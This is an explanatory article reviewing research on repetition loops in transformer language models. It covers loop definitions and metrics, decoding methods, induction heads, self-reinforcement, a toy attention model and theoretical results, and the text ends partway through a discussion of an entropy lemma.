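# Repetition loops and copy suppression in transformer language models

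## What is a repetition loop, and how does a transformer copy from its own context?

A repetition loop is a failure of text generation in which a language model, from some point on, repeats the same stretch of text over and over. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) gives a typical example. While continuing ordinary prose, a small open model from the Pythia family wrote "The ruthenium complexes are more efficient catalysts than the iridium complexes", which is fine as chemistry prose, and then repeated that sentence without ever writing anything else.

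Repetition loops occur in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and in the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Both are transformers, a network design built around attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Some heads copy by raising the probability that an earlier stretch of text occurs again. This usually helps, because names, technical terms and program variables often recur. In a loop, the same heads act on the model's own output. Other heads lower the probability of tokens already in the text, so a loop also means that this suppression was too weak to prevent the repetition.

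### What counts as a loop

A token is the unit a model reads and writes: a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a punctuation mark. Write the output as a sequence of tokens w_1, w_2, w_3 and so on. Mahaut and Franzon define a loop by a starting point T and a cycle length n such that

w_t = w_{t+n} for every t ≥ T.

The text before T can be anything, but from T on, each token equals the token n places later. If some n satisfies the equation, so do 2n and 3n, so "cycle length" means the smallest value that works. Real outputs are finite, so the condition applies only up to the end of the output. A cycle can start partway through a sentence. In the ruthenium case, it starts at the word "iridium", near the end of the sentence.

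A model that reads only a fixed number of recent tokens and always writes the most probable next one must eventually repeat itself if it never stops. There are finitely many contexts of that length, and the same context always leads to the same continuation. But that could take longer than anyone would ever run a computer, so this argument doesn't explain why loops start so early and are so short. Mahaut and Franzon gave the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue with its most probable token every time. In 82% of cases the output fell into a cycle, and the cycles averaged about 25 tokens.

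The shortest loops have n = 1 and repeat a single word or digit. Phrase and sentence loops, like the ruthenium one, have cycles ranging from a few tokens to whole paragraphs. Paraphrased loops do not satisfy the equation, because the wording changes while the content stays the same. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The model was given a competition problem in which twelve letters form six two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order. It kept restating this fact, writing that the word is "the two letters in alphabetical order", then "the two letters in order", then the same again with "therefore" in front. It tried another approach, returned to the restatements, and ended up alternating indefinitely between a few nearly identical sentences.

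Models may commonly paraphrase themselves before they repeat themselves verbatim. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) sorted the sentences of looping outputs into 200 clusters by the network's internal state as it wrote each one. In statement loops, where the model repeats a line of argument, the sequence of clusters became periodic before the wording did. They distinguished these from numerical loops, in which a long calculation decays into a repeating string of digits.

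A definition that requires exact repetition is therefore too narrow for reasoning models. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) allows small local substitutions as long as the same pattern keeps coming back, but it also requires the output to reach its length limit without finishing. A deliberate restatement does not count as a loop, and neither does a repeated equation followed by a normal ending.

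### Counting loops

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The simplest measure of repetition is the share of a text's n-grams that are repeats, which is one minus the ratio of distinct n-grams to total n-grams. A 200-token passage that only repeats a 25-token cycle contains 197 four-token runs, 25 of them distinct, so the share is 1 − 25/197, or 87%. This share is hard to interpret without a human baseline, because people repeat themselves too. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) marks the repeated words both in a passage of Wikipedia text and in the output of a GPT-2 model trained on such text. The share also doesn't distinguish one tight loop from a lot of scattered reuse.

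The other common measure is a threshold. Pipis and colleagues call a response looping if some 30-gram appears in it at least 20 times. Using 20-grams or 40-grams, or requiring 30 occurrences, shifted the rates by a few percentage points and did not change how the models ranked. When they relaxed the test to a 10-gram appearing 10 times, the share of responses counted as looping rose from 4% to 49% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. They read the additional responses and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using one algebraic expression.

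The strict threshold also misses some loops. In a pure loop with cycle length n, the twentieth copy of a 30-gram is complete after 19n + 30 tokens, which is 505 tokens for a 25-token cycle. Within the 30,000 tokens that Pipis and colleagues allowed, the test can register cycles of up to roughly 1,580 tokens, so it could miss a model that restarts a very long argument from the beginning. In a 200-token passage, it would catch only cycles of eight tokens or fewer. Rates of "looping" from different papers are therefore seldom comparable.

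Neither count reliably detects paraphrased loops. For these, *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) uses a cruder measure, the share of sentences in a response that contain a keyword from a fixed list of "cyclic" expressions. This is easy to compute, but it doesn't distinguish a sentence that begins a useful correction from one that begins another unproductive repetition, and the paper presents it only as a proxy.

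### From scores to text

A language model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying probabilities for one token at a time, each conditional on the tokens before it. At every step the network produces a score, the logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ),

where u_i is the logit of token i and τ is the temperature. Suppose there are just three candidates, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 the first rises to 87%. At temperature 2 it falls to 51%. Only differences between logits matter, so anything in the network that adds a constant to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds against every other token by a fixed factor.

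A decoding method then chooses a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, and sampling approaches the same behavior as the temperature approaches zero. Beam search keeps several partial continuations and returns the one with the highest total probability. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top candidates whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and draws from that set. With p = 0.9, the example above keeps two tokens, since 67% and 24% add up to 91%, and drops the third. With p = 0, only the top token remains, so the method is the same as greedy decoding.

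Top-p sampling comes from the work that started the modern discussion of loops. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large under each of many decoding rules, starting every passage from the opening of a real web page. They counted a passage as repetitive if a phrase of two tokens or more occurred at least three times in a row at its end. They also computed perplexity, which is the inverse of the typical probability the model gives to each token: low perplexity means text the model finds predictable. (Top-k sampling, in the table, draws from the k most probable tokens.)

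| Source of the text | Passages ending in repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 0.22% | 22.73 |

Nearly three quarters of the passages generated by greedy decoding ended in a loop. The figure for beam search somewhat understates its tendency to loop, because wider beams also produce shorter texts, which leave less room for loops. Sampling from the full distribution rarely produced loops, but the text became incoherent and in one case described a made-up migrating animal called "umidauda".

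The perplexity column shows that the model assigns higher probability to the repetitive text than to the human passages. The repetitive text's perplexity of 1.50 corresponds to a typical probability of about 67% per token, compared with about 8% for the human passages. Holtzman and colleagues point out that the repetition therefore doesn't come from the decoding rule failing to find highly probable text. People seldom choose the most predictable word several times in a row, which the paper conjectures is a property of language itself, since speakers avoid stating the obvious. It concludes that larger models with the same training objective are unlikely to fix the problem.

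The evidence for that forecast is mixed. Pipis and colleagues report that looping grew milder as models got bigger and their instruction data improved, but returned with reasoning models. The conjecture explains why human text is not the most probable text, but not why the most probable text repeats itself when it could have been bland and varied. Explaining that requires looking at how the network computes its logits.

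### Inside the network

At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token at that position. In each layer, every attention head adds a vector to it, and so does the MLP, a block of artificial neurons that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get the logits for the next token.

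An attention head has two separable parts. The QK (query-key) circuit determines where the head attends. It compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and the positions whose keys match the query better get more weight. The OV (output-value) circuit determines what the head writes. It transforms the residual stream at the attended positions, and the head adds the results, weighted by attention, to the residual stream at the current position. The information a head passes on from a token can therefore differ from the information that made the head attend to it.

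Because the residual stream is a running sum, the model's prediction so far can be read at an intermediate layer. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does this by applying the unembedding to the stream at that layer, as though the network ended there. Applying the unembedding to a single head's output shows which tokens that head promotes and which it demotes. Mahaut and Franzon refine this method by fitting an additional linear map for each head, so that the head's reading matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. They then compare the score of the token that would continue the cycle with that of the highest-scoring alternative.

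Readings of this kind are correlational, but two interventions provide causal evidence. In ablation, the experimenter removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with its average over many texts, and measures what changes. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves the output of one component, inserts it into a run on a second prompt, and checks whether the prediction moves towards that of the first run.

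### The induction circuit

The best understood copying mechanism is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, building on their earlier analysis of two-layer networks. It operates on text of the form A B … A, such as a page of the first Harry Potter book where "Dursley" has followed "Mrs" and "Mrs" has now appeared again. The circuit involves two heads in different layers.

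1. When the model processes the first "Dursley", a previous-token head in an early layer attends one place back, to "Mrs", and writes a mark into the residual stream at the position of "Dursley". In effect the mark reads "preceded by Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token. Its keys come from the marks that the previous-token head left, so the best match is the position of the first "Dursley".
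3. The OV circuit of the induction head copies the identity of the token at that position. The result points in the direction that raises the logit of "Dursley".

If the model then writes "Dursley", that becomes the current token, and the same steps raise the logit of whatever followed it the first time. By repeating these steps, one pair of heads can reproduce a passage of any length, even one that makes no sense. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by a test on a sequence of random tokens shown twice. A head qualifies if, on the second showing, it attends to the token that came next the first time and raises that token's probability.

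The circuit needs two layers because the attention score between two positions depends only on the vectors at those positions. In the first layer, the vector at "Dursley" contains no information about the word before it, so an earlier head has to add that information for a later head to use. Olsson and colleagues tested this reasoning by changing the architecture so that each key was mixed with the key of the preceding position. With this change, one-layer models, which otherwise never form induction heads, showed the improvement that these heads bring.

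GPT-2 appears to have a second way of doing the same job. In this version, an earlier head attends from the current "Mrs" to the previous one and copies its position in the text. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. Both versions produce the same output, so behavioural tests can't distinguish them.

Training favors such a circuit because a name that has occurred once in a document is far more likely to occur again than its frequency in the language would suggest, and the induction rule works even for names that never appeared in training. To measure the benefit, Olsson and colleagues compared prediction error at the 500th token of a text with that at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, the advantage of the later token jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there.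 (A gain of 0.4 nats means that the correct token gets about one and a half times the probability.) Induction heads formed abruptly in the same window, and the change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall training curve. After the change, models were better at predicting the final token of "The Dursleys", a phrase the passage repeats, but worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

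Olsson and colleagues also argued that induction heads account for most of what models learn from their context. Their evidence is stronger for small models than for large ones. In small networks without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this in-context learning. For their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, they had no ablations and relied on the observation that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2025 that heads encoding the task a prompt sets matter more than induction heads when a model learns a task from examples. The explanation of repetition loops depends on a narrower claim, that induction heads copy repeated sequences, which these findings don't challenge.

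The circuit treats text from the user and text the model has just written the same way. Once the output has gone through one full cycle, every token of the next cycle has an earlier occurrence that the induction head can copy, and the model becomes more confident in the repeat with each further cycle. But a single earlier occurrence is not enough to cause a loop. Almost any page of prose repeats words often enough to give an induction head something to copy on nearly every line, yet most text does not loop. The head's output is added to everything else the network has computed about the next token, and some other heads lower the same logit that it raises.

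### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Token-by-token copying fits verbatim loops well but paraphrased loops poorly, because in a paraphrase the next token often differs from the one that followed earlier. Olsson and colleagues noticed that some of their induction heads did more than literal copying. When the context held the same passage in English, French and German, one of these heads attended to the word in another language that corresponded to the upcoming word.

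Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models largely use separate sets of heads to copy single tokens and whole words. To find the word-copying heads, they used words that models split into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt contained a string of random tokens followed by such a word, then the same string again followed by the word's first token. In a second version, they replaced the first half of the prompt so that there was nothing to copy. They then patched the output of one head at a time from the first version into the second, at the position just before "w", and measured whether "ax" became more likely one step later. A head that copies only single tokens could help predict "w" but not "ax", so a head that makes "ax" more likely is presumably carrying the whole word. To find the token-copying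 heads, they repeated the procedure with random tokens in place of the word and measured the effect on the immediate next token.

In four open models (Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b), few of the heads that ranked highest for copying tokens also ranked highest for copying concepts. A token-copying head attends to the next token to be copied, while a concept-copying head tends to attend to the last token of the next word, where earlier studies had found that models gather a word's meaning. Any single head had a tiny effect. The strongest concept-copying head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the later token by about a tenth of a percentage point. The evidence for two routes therefore comes mostly from experiments in which Feucht and colleagues ablated many heads together.

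For this, they gave the models a numbered list of ten words and a second, parallel list to complete. The second list contained English translations, synonyms or antonyms of the first, or an exact copy of it, using either English words or meaningless token strings. When the outputs of the top token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b were replaced with their averages, the model could no longer copy meaningless strings but could still translate and produce synonyms and antonyms. Replacing the outputs of the concept-copying heads in the same way impaired those three tasks but not the copying of meaningless strings. The model could still copy English words after either change, because either set of heads is enough for that task.

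When Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b and prompted it to copy a sentence, the model paraphrased the sentence instead. "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" became "I have reread my comments on his lines". After the same ablation, Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as a different construction that builds the same list.

Feucht and colleagues did not study runaway repetition, so applying their findings to it is inference, but two consequences seem likely. Token-copying and concept-copying heads could both sustain a loop made of real words, so disabling the token-copying heads might leave a model that repeats the same idea in different words. Concept-copying heads could also produce the paraphrased repetition that precedes some verbatim loops, before the token-copying heads have an exact match to copy from.

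The two routes separate more cleanly in some models than in others. In OLMo-2-7b, ablating the concept-copying heads also impaired the copying of nonsense, and some of those heads had been token copiers earlier in training. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating the token-copying heads also impaired translation. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result. They note that the model was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion or more for the other three, and suggest that its two kinds of head may still be partly fused. Mahaut and Franzon ran their loop experiments on Pythia models, so the two routes may not be cleanly separated there.

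## Why does each repeat make the next one more likely?

An induction head can copy a sentence after a single earlier occurrence, but a loop continues only if the model outputs the copied token at every step. The probability of a repeat rises with each repeat already in the context, an effect called self-reinforcement. Holtzman and colleagues published examples of it in 2019, and Xu, Liu and colleagues measured it systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022).

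### Repeating a sentence a hundred times

Xu and colleagues trained a 750-million-parameter transformer on Wikitext-103, a collection of over 100 million words from Wikipedia. They pasted 100 repeats of a sentence into the model's context and recorded the probability the model gave each token in every copy. For example, in "I love oranges. I love oranges.", they compared the probability of "oranges" after the second "I love" with its probability after the first. They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from a corpus of books, and 1,000 strings of words drawn at random from the vocabulary.

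Their main measure is the average token probability of the nth repeat,

TP_n = (1/L) Σ_l p(x_{n,l} | all earlier tokens),

where L is the number of tokens in the sentence and x_{n,l} is the lth token of that repeat. TP_0 is the average for the original sentence. They also counted the tokens whose probability had risen above its original value, and the tokens that had both risen and become the model's first choice. Greedy decoding would write the tokens in this last group.

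In all three sets, more than 90% of tokens had a higher probability the second time the sentence appeared than the first. All three measures then kept rising with further repeats until they levelled off. People rarely repeat sentences this way when they write, and only 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103 are immediate repeats of the one before.

These probabilities are conditional on the repeat having already reached the token, so they show more about how strongly the model continues a repeat than about what makes it start one. Xu and colleagues inserted the repeats by hand because generated loops often contain small changes that spoil a token-by-token comparison, and because they wanted to know whether the effect extends to sentences the model would never write. The probability of "located" rose in the same way in one loop that the model generated by greedy decoding, about a crater "located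 on the southern edge of the northern highlands".

Xu and colleagues sorted the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by their original probability. With repetition, the probability of sentences in the likelier groups levelled off at higher values. Random strings gained least. Greedy decoding produces sentences to which the model already assigns high probability, and these reinforce themselves most.

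The measurements also rule out the simpler explanation that the model loops because it picks each word based only on the word before it, like a first-order Markov chain. In such a chain, "oranges" would be equally likely after every "love", no matter how many repeats came before. Xu and colleagues then built a training method, DITTO, that teaches a model to lower the probability of repeats, but they did not identify what in the network raises it.

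### How little has to repeat

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, ran similar tests on two families of open models, OPT (125 million to 30 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 to 65 billion). When they repeated "Answer is A" in the smallest LLaMA's input, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. In every model they tested, repeating a sentence made it more likely.

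They disagree with Xu and colleagues about random text. In their experiments, repeating even a string of random tokens raised its probability from near zero to near 1. They suggest that the cause is the size of their models and of the training data, which reached trillions of tokens for the largest model. They list the earlier model at 150 million parameters, but Xu and colleagues report 750 million, so the size gap is smaller than they thought for some of the comparison. If they are right about the cause, scale makes a model better at continuing any repeated text, whether or not it makes sense.

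They then tested how much of a sentence has to recur for the effect to appear. They repeated random strings, keeping a few chosen tokens fixed and replacing the rest with new random tokens in each copy. When the two fixed tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repeats. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, and the size of the gap hardly mattered. Fixing four tokens had a stronger effect than fixing two, which suggests that several earlier tokens contribute to the rise in each token's probability when a sentence repeats. The effect was stronger in larger models, especially across gaps.

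An experiment by Yan and colleagues connects this reinforcement to the induction circuit, which depends on a previous-token head. When they blocked every token in LLaMA-65B from attending to the token just before it, the reinforcement of neighbouring pairs shrank by a factor of ten. The block is crude because it also disables everything else that relies on attention to the previous token, but the drop is what we would expect if the induction circuit were responsible.

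Training may produce this effect because ordinary text has the same pattern. In 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, split into windows of 1,024, Yan and colleagues found that the more often a token had already occurred in a window, the more likely it was to occur again. They also trained three models of 267 million parameters to predict the last quarter of a passage from the rest. One was given the earlier text intact, another had the tokens that would recur later masked out, and the third had an equal number of random tokens masked out. The model trained without the recurring tokens ended with the highest prediction error.

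Raising a token's probability each time it appears is therefore a good strategy for predicting human text. But when the model generates text, the count partly reflects its own earlier choices. Treating that count as fresh evidence about the document makes the model more likely to repeat those choices. This interpretation goes beyond the Wikipedia counts, which cover scattered recurrences and include few of the back-to-back repeats that make up a loop.

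The same effect helps when a prompt gives a model examples to follow. Repeated "Answer:" lines lead it to reply with a letter instead of a paragraph. But the effect can also mislead the model. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B five worked multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and rearranged the options so that every answer was D. Compared with a balanced set of examples, this raised the model's accuracy from 60% to 77% on new questions whose answer was D, and lowered it from 64% to 58% on the others.

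### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work has also found self-reinforcement, but the number of repeats can't be the only thing that sets the probability of the next one. Mahaut and Franzon compared loops that Pythia models fell into by themselves with loops that they induced by putting repeats in the prompt. The probability of a cycle rose with each repetition in both cases. But even though the tokens were identical, the models gave them high probability from the early cycles of their own loops, while in the induced loops the probability started lower and rose gradually.

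The effect also occurs in speech. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examines models that listen and speak at the same time and can get stuck on words such as "yeah" and "okay" in long conversations. In one of them, PersonaPlex, the word that came to dominate was already becoming more frequent before the model got stuck on it. The researchers also inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often the model said it in the next 20 seconds. Both models tested said "purple" more often when it had been inserted more times. The evidence for reasoning models is less direct. Duan and colleagues found that attention to the most recent tokens rises abnormally once a chain of thought starts looping.

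### A toy model

A small calculation with made-up parameters illustrates how one induction head could produce these curves.

Suppose the context has T positions, and m of them match what the head is looking for, meaning that each holds the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The head scores every matching position 4 above every other position. Attention passes scores through a softmax, so the share of attention that lands on the matches is

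A = m·e⁴ / (m·e⁴ + T − m).

The head adds 8A to the logit of the copied token, which is 8 at full attention (A = 1). Without the head, that token has a probability of 0.1, which is odds of 1 to 9, or log-odds of −2.2. Adding 8A to the logit adds 8A to the log-odds. The table shows the results at T = 200 for this token and for one that starts at a probability of 0.01.

| Matching positions | Attention on them | Logits added | Probability, starting at 0.1 | Probability, starting at 0.01 |
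|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 4.7 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 5.9 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Ten-token loop fills the context | 0.86 | 6.9 | 0.991 | 0.91 |

The head's weights and the score it gives a match are the same in every row. Only the number of matches increases, and they all support predicting the same token.

The last row shows the upper limit. If a ten-token loop goes on long enough, a tenth of all positions match and nine tenths don't, so attention to the matching positions approaches e⁴/(e⁴ + 9) = 0.86 and the log-odds approach 4.67. Xu and colleagues' curves have the same shape. They also found that more likely sentences rise in probability faster and end higher, and the final column shows the same pattern.

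The toy model underestimates how likely repetition becomes in random text. A token that starts with a probability of 1 in 32,000 would reach only about 3%, even with the loop filling the context. To raise it to 99%, roughly the level needed to match the results of Yan and colleagues, the head would have to add about 17 logits at full attention instead of 8. Large models may have many copying heads acting together, or heads that each add more to the token's logit.

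How long the loop lasts depends on how tokens are chosen. At the ceiling, sampling at temperature 1 has a 0.93% chance of leaving the loop at each token, so the loop lasts about 108 tokens, or 11 cycles, on average. Temperature 0.5 doubles the log-odds of copying to 9.34 if all the other tokens are treated as one alternative, which raises the average to about 1,100 cycles. The average is even longer if they are treated separately, because lowering the temperature reduces the probability of each unlikely token relative to the copied one. Greedy decoding never leaves the loop, because the copied token is always the most likely.

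At the start of a loop, when the text has occurred only once before and each token has a 0.38 probability of being copied, a sampler would copy ten tokens in a row about once in 15,000 attempts. Greedy decoding would copy all ten, provided that no other token had a probability above 0.38 at any step. This partly explains why loops are so common under greedy decoding and so rare when the model samples from its full distribution.

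A single repeat also raises the probability less in a longer text, because the attention formula depends only on the proportion of positions that match. One match among 2,000 positions would raise it from 0.1 to just 0.12. For the same reason, the probability levels off at a lower value for longer cycles. With a cycle of 25 tokens, it levels off at 0.97, and a sampler at temperature 1 would leave the loop after little more than one cycle.

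The toy model leaves out a lot. It has only one head, while real models have many, some of which match several preceding tokens at once and so might score a match higher as the repeated stretch grows. It doesn't account for position, although real attention often favours recent tokens. All ten tokens in the cycle start at the same probability, whereas in a real sentence some words are nearly certain and others are points where the model is more likely to leave the loop. The toy model also counts a single different token as leaving the loop, although a real model could write a different word and then return to the same sentence.

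The toy model also has no MLP layers. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on recognising patterned strings such as "XHXH" from ten examples. Switching off a few induction heads severely reduced its performance, and so did switching off neurons in the last layers that become more active when text repeats. They suggest that the heads detect the pattern and the neurons then enforce it. If so, self-reinforcement has a second stage that the toy model lacks. The toy model also has no heads that suppress copying. Such heads would lower the copied token's logit and might hold its probability down.

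### Loops as attractors

Researchers often call a loop an attractor, a term from dynamical systems. A dynamical system has a state and a rule that turns each state into the next. An attractor is a set of states that nearby states move towards and then stay in. Greedy decoding fits this description well because the state is the context and the rule appends the most probable token. Self-reinforcement draws the output into the loop, since each repeat makes the next one more likely. The term is looser with sampling, because the output tends to stay in a loop but can still leave.

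Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, looked for literal attractors. He let 17 models see only the last two tokens, applied greedy decoding over and over from 96 random starting pairs, and recorded where each run ended. In eight of the models, a large share of the runs ended with one token, often a line break, repeating forever. A model that sees only two tokens can't count earlier repeats, so these attractors exist without self-reinforcement. But they may have little to do with ordinary loops, because the effect disappeared in four of six models when they could see 16 tokens, and the study involved no normal text generation.

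Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025) quantify this idea in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*. They treat the log-probabilities that a model assigns to its whole vocabulary at each step as a point in space, then compute S(ε), the share of all pairs of points that lie closer together than ε. If S(ε) grows in proportion to ε^d when ε is small, d is the correlation dimension. Points spread evenly along a line have d = 1, because halving ε halves the number of neighbours within that distance, and points spread evenly over a surface have d = 2. A sequence that visits the same few points forever has d = 0, because S(ε) stays the same however small ε becomes.

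The dimension averaged 6.27 on articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and 1.83 on explicitly repetitive text. Self-reinforcement may be why the second figure isn't zero, since the probabilities keep shifting from cycle to cycle even when the words stay the same. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also had GPT-4o write normal and deliberately repetitive answers to 20 questions. The gap there was much narrower, with 5.04 for the normal answers and 3.80 for the repetitive ones. Incoherent answers scored 3.96, so although low dimension goes with repetition, it isn't specific to it.

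They describe degeneration as a sudden collapse onto a lower-dimensional attractor, and say that such collapses are "generally irreversible". They compare this to a boundary crisis, in which a chaotic system's attractor abruptly breaks down and the system moves elsewhere. Their measurements support the claim about lower dimension much better than the claim about irreversibility, because the main experiments never try to push a model out of a loop. There is also some evidence against irreversibility. Xu and colleagues discuss an earlier finding by Tianxing He and others that models can recover from a repetitive opening and write good text if they sample from the full distribution. Xu and colleagues explain that one unexpected token breaks the match with the earlier copies. Whether a model can escape a loop therefore depends on the decoding method as well as the network.

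### What theory can prove

The mathematics of a full transformer reading its own output is intractable at present, but Ildiz, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Self-Attention to Markov Models*, worked it out for a very small one. Their model is a single attention layer with no MLP and, in the main analysis, no information about position. Under their assumptions, which tie the input and output encodings of each token tightly together, the model can only write tokens that are already in its context. If the last token is i, it writes token j with probability

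P(j) = m_j π_ij / Σ_k m_k π_ik,

where m_j is the share of the context that consists of token j, and π_ij is a fixed preference for j after i. The toy model's attention formula is a special case, with a preference e⁴ times as great for matching positions as for the rest. The difference is that here the attention is itself the probability of the next token.

Each time the model writes a token, that token's share m_j rises, and so does its chance of being written again. Pólya's urn works similarly. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. In the classic urn, the proportions of the colours settle at values that depend on chance in the early draws.

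Ildiz and colleagues show that a small built-in preference can determine which token takes over the text. In their two-token example, the fixed preferences are 1 − p for the strong token and p for the weak one, regardless of which token came last. If p is below one half, the expected share of the weak token after t steps shrinks at least about as fast as t^(−q), where q = 1 − p/(1 − p). If p = 0.4, the weak token would make up 40% of the text without feedback. With feedback, q is one third, and the weak token's share falls about tenfold each time the text gets a thousand times longer. The strong token comes to dominate whatever the opening proportions were, which is similar to Xu and colleagues' finding that more likely sentences reinforce themselves more.

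They also prove that if every preference is above zero, every token in the prompt keeps recurring forever, though more and more rarely. The token proportions therefore collapse, but the output never settles permanently on one token. This behavior is closer to the toy model's sampler than to greedy decoding, and it fits poorly with the idea of an attractor that nothing escapes.

For larger vocabularies, the evidence comes from simulation. The model started with random preferences over six tokens and generated 500 tokens, by the end producing almost only one of the six. When no token was allowed to follow itself, two tokens took over instead, since each could still reinforce the other.

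The paper proves that attention fed on its own output can be enough to produce collapse, even with no fault in the training data or the decoding rule. Its abstract presents this as a mathematical explanation of why modern language models repeat themselves, but the proof covers only two tokens, and the model it describes responds only to how often each token has occurred and which came last. The model has a single layer and therefore no induction head, so it can't reproduce a whole sentence in order, as real models do when they loop.

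## Which heads and neurons keep a loop going, and are they always the same?

Induction heads are the obvious candidates for sustaining a loop, because they copy whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case for this in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, arguing that these heads come to dominate the output during a loop and leave the other heads with little influence. Other experiments suggest that MLP neurons also contribute, and that two loops with identical words can depend on different heads.

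### Asking a model to repeat a word 512 times

Wang and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to repeat a given token between 2 and 512 times, doubling the count at each step. The five models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 billion and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. For counts above 8, the researchers supplied the first eight tokens of the answer. All the models tended to write too many copies, and response length rose sharply with the requested count. The models tended to run on when repeating common words and numbers, but often stopped early with rare tokens.

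A model that has lost count would overshoot, because it has no signal for when to stop. Wang and colleagues therefore can't conclude that the models are not simply miscounting just because they mostly overshoot.

To find the induction heads, they used activation patching on strings of random tokens. Each string contained a prefix token followed by a copy token, and ended with the prefix token again, so an induction head should predict the copy token next. They patched each head's output in turn from a run on this clean string into a run on a corrupted one, in which a random token replaced the copy token. The head's score is

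I = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_corrupt) / (ℓ_clean − ℓ_corrupt),

where each ℓ is the logit of the copy token in the run named. Suppose the logit is 12 in the clean run, 4 in the corrupted run, and 6 after patching one head. That head scores (6 − 4)/(12 − 4) = 0.25, so it restores a quarter of the difference. A head with a negative score lowers the logit.

Wang and colleagues count the 2% of heads with the highest scores as induction heads. The score is high mainly for heads whose OV circuits carry the copied token. The standard induction circuit also needs a previous-token head, but such a head would score close to zero because the prefix is the same in both runs.

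They then define a dominance ratio, which is the share of all the heads' influence at a given step that comes from the induction heads:

D = Σ_induction |I| / Σ_all |I|.

They call the model's state "toxic" when D reaches 0.65. They tracked D in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over 512 generated tokens. D rose sharply when the task was to repeat a token 512 times, and stayed fairly low when the model answered questions from two exam benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge.

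The ratio uses absolute values, so a head that suppresses the copied token adds to the total just like a head that promotes it. If opposing heads grew stronger during a loop, D would fall even if the copying heads promoted the token as strongly as before. The score also requires a copy token and a corrupted run, and the paper doesn't explain what these would be when the model is answering an exam question.

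The choice of task is a bigger problem. The prompt asks for repetition, so the model fails only when it continues past the 512th copy, whereas most loops that trouble users start without such a request. The task also can't separate induction from simpler kinds of copying. In a run of one word, every position holds the same token, so any head that copies a token from the run will promote the right word, whichever position it attends to. The heads that Wang and colleagues identified may well contribute more as the run gets longer, but not necessarily through induction.

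### A proof that asks for too much entropy

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why dominance leads to a loop. It concerns entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and reaches its maximum, log|V|, when all |V| tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. Their lemma states that when D is above the threshold, entropy falls at each step by an average of at least

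k · D · log|V|,

where k is a positive constant.

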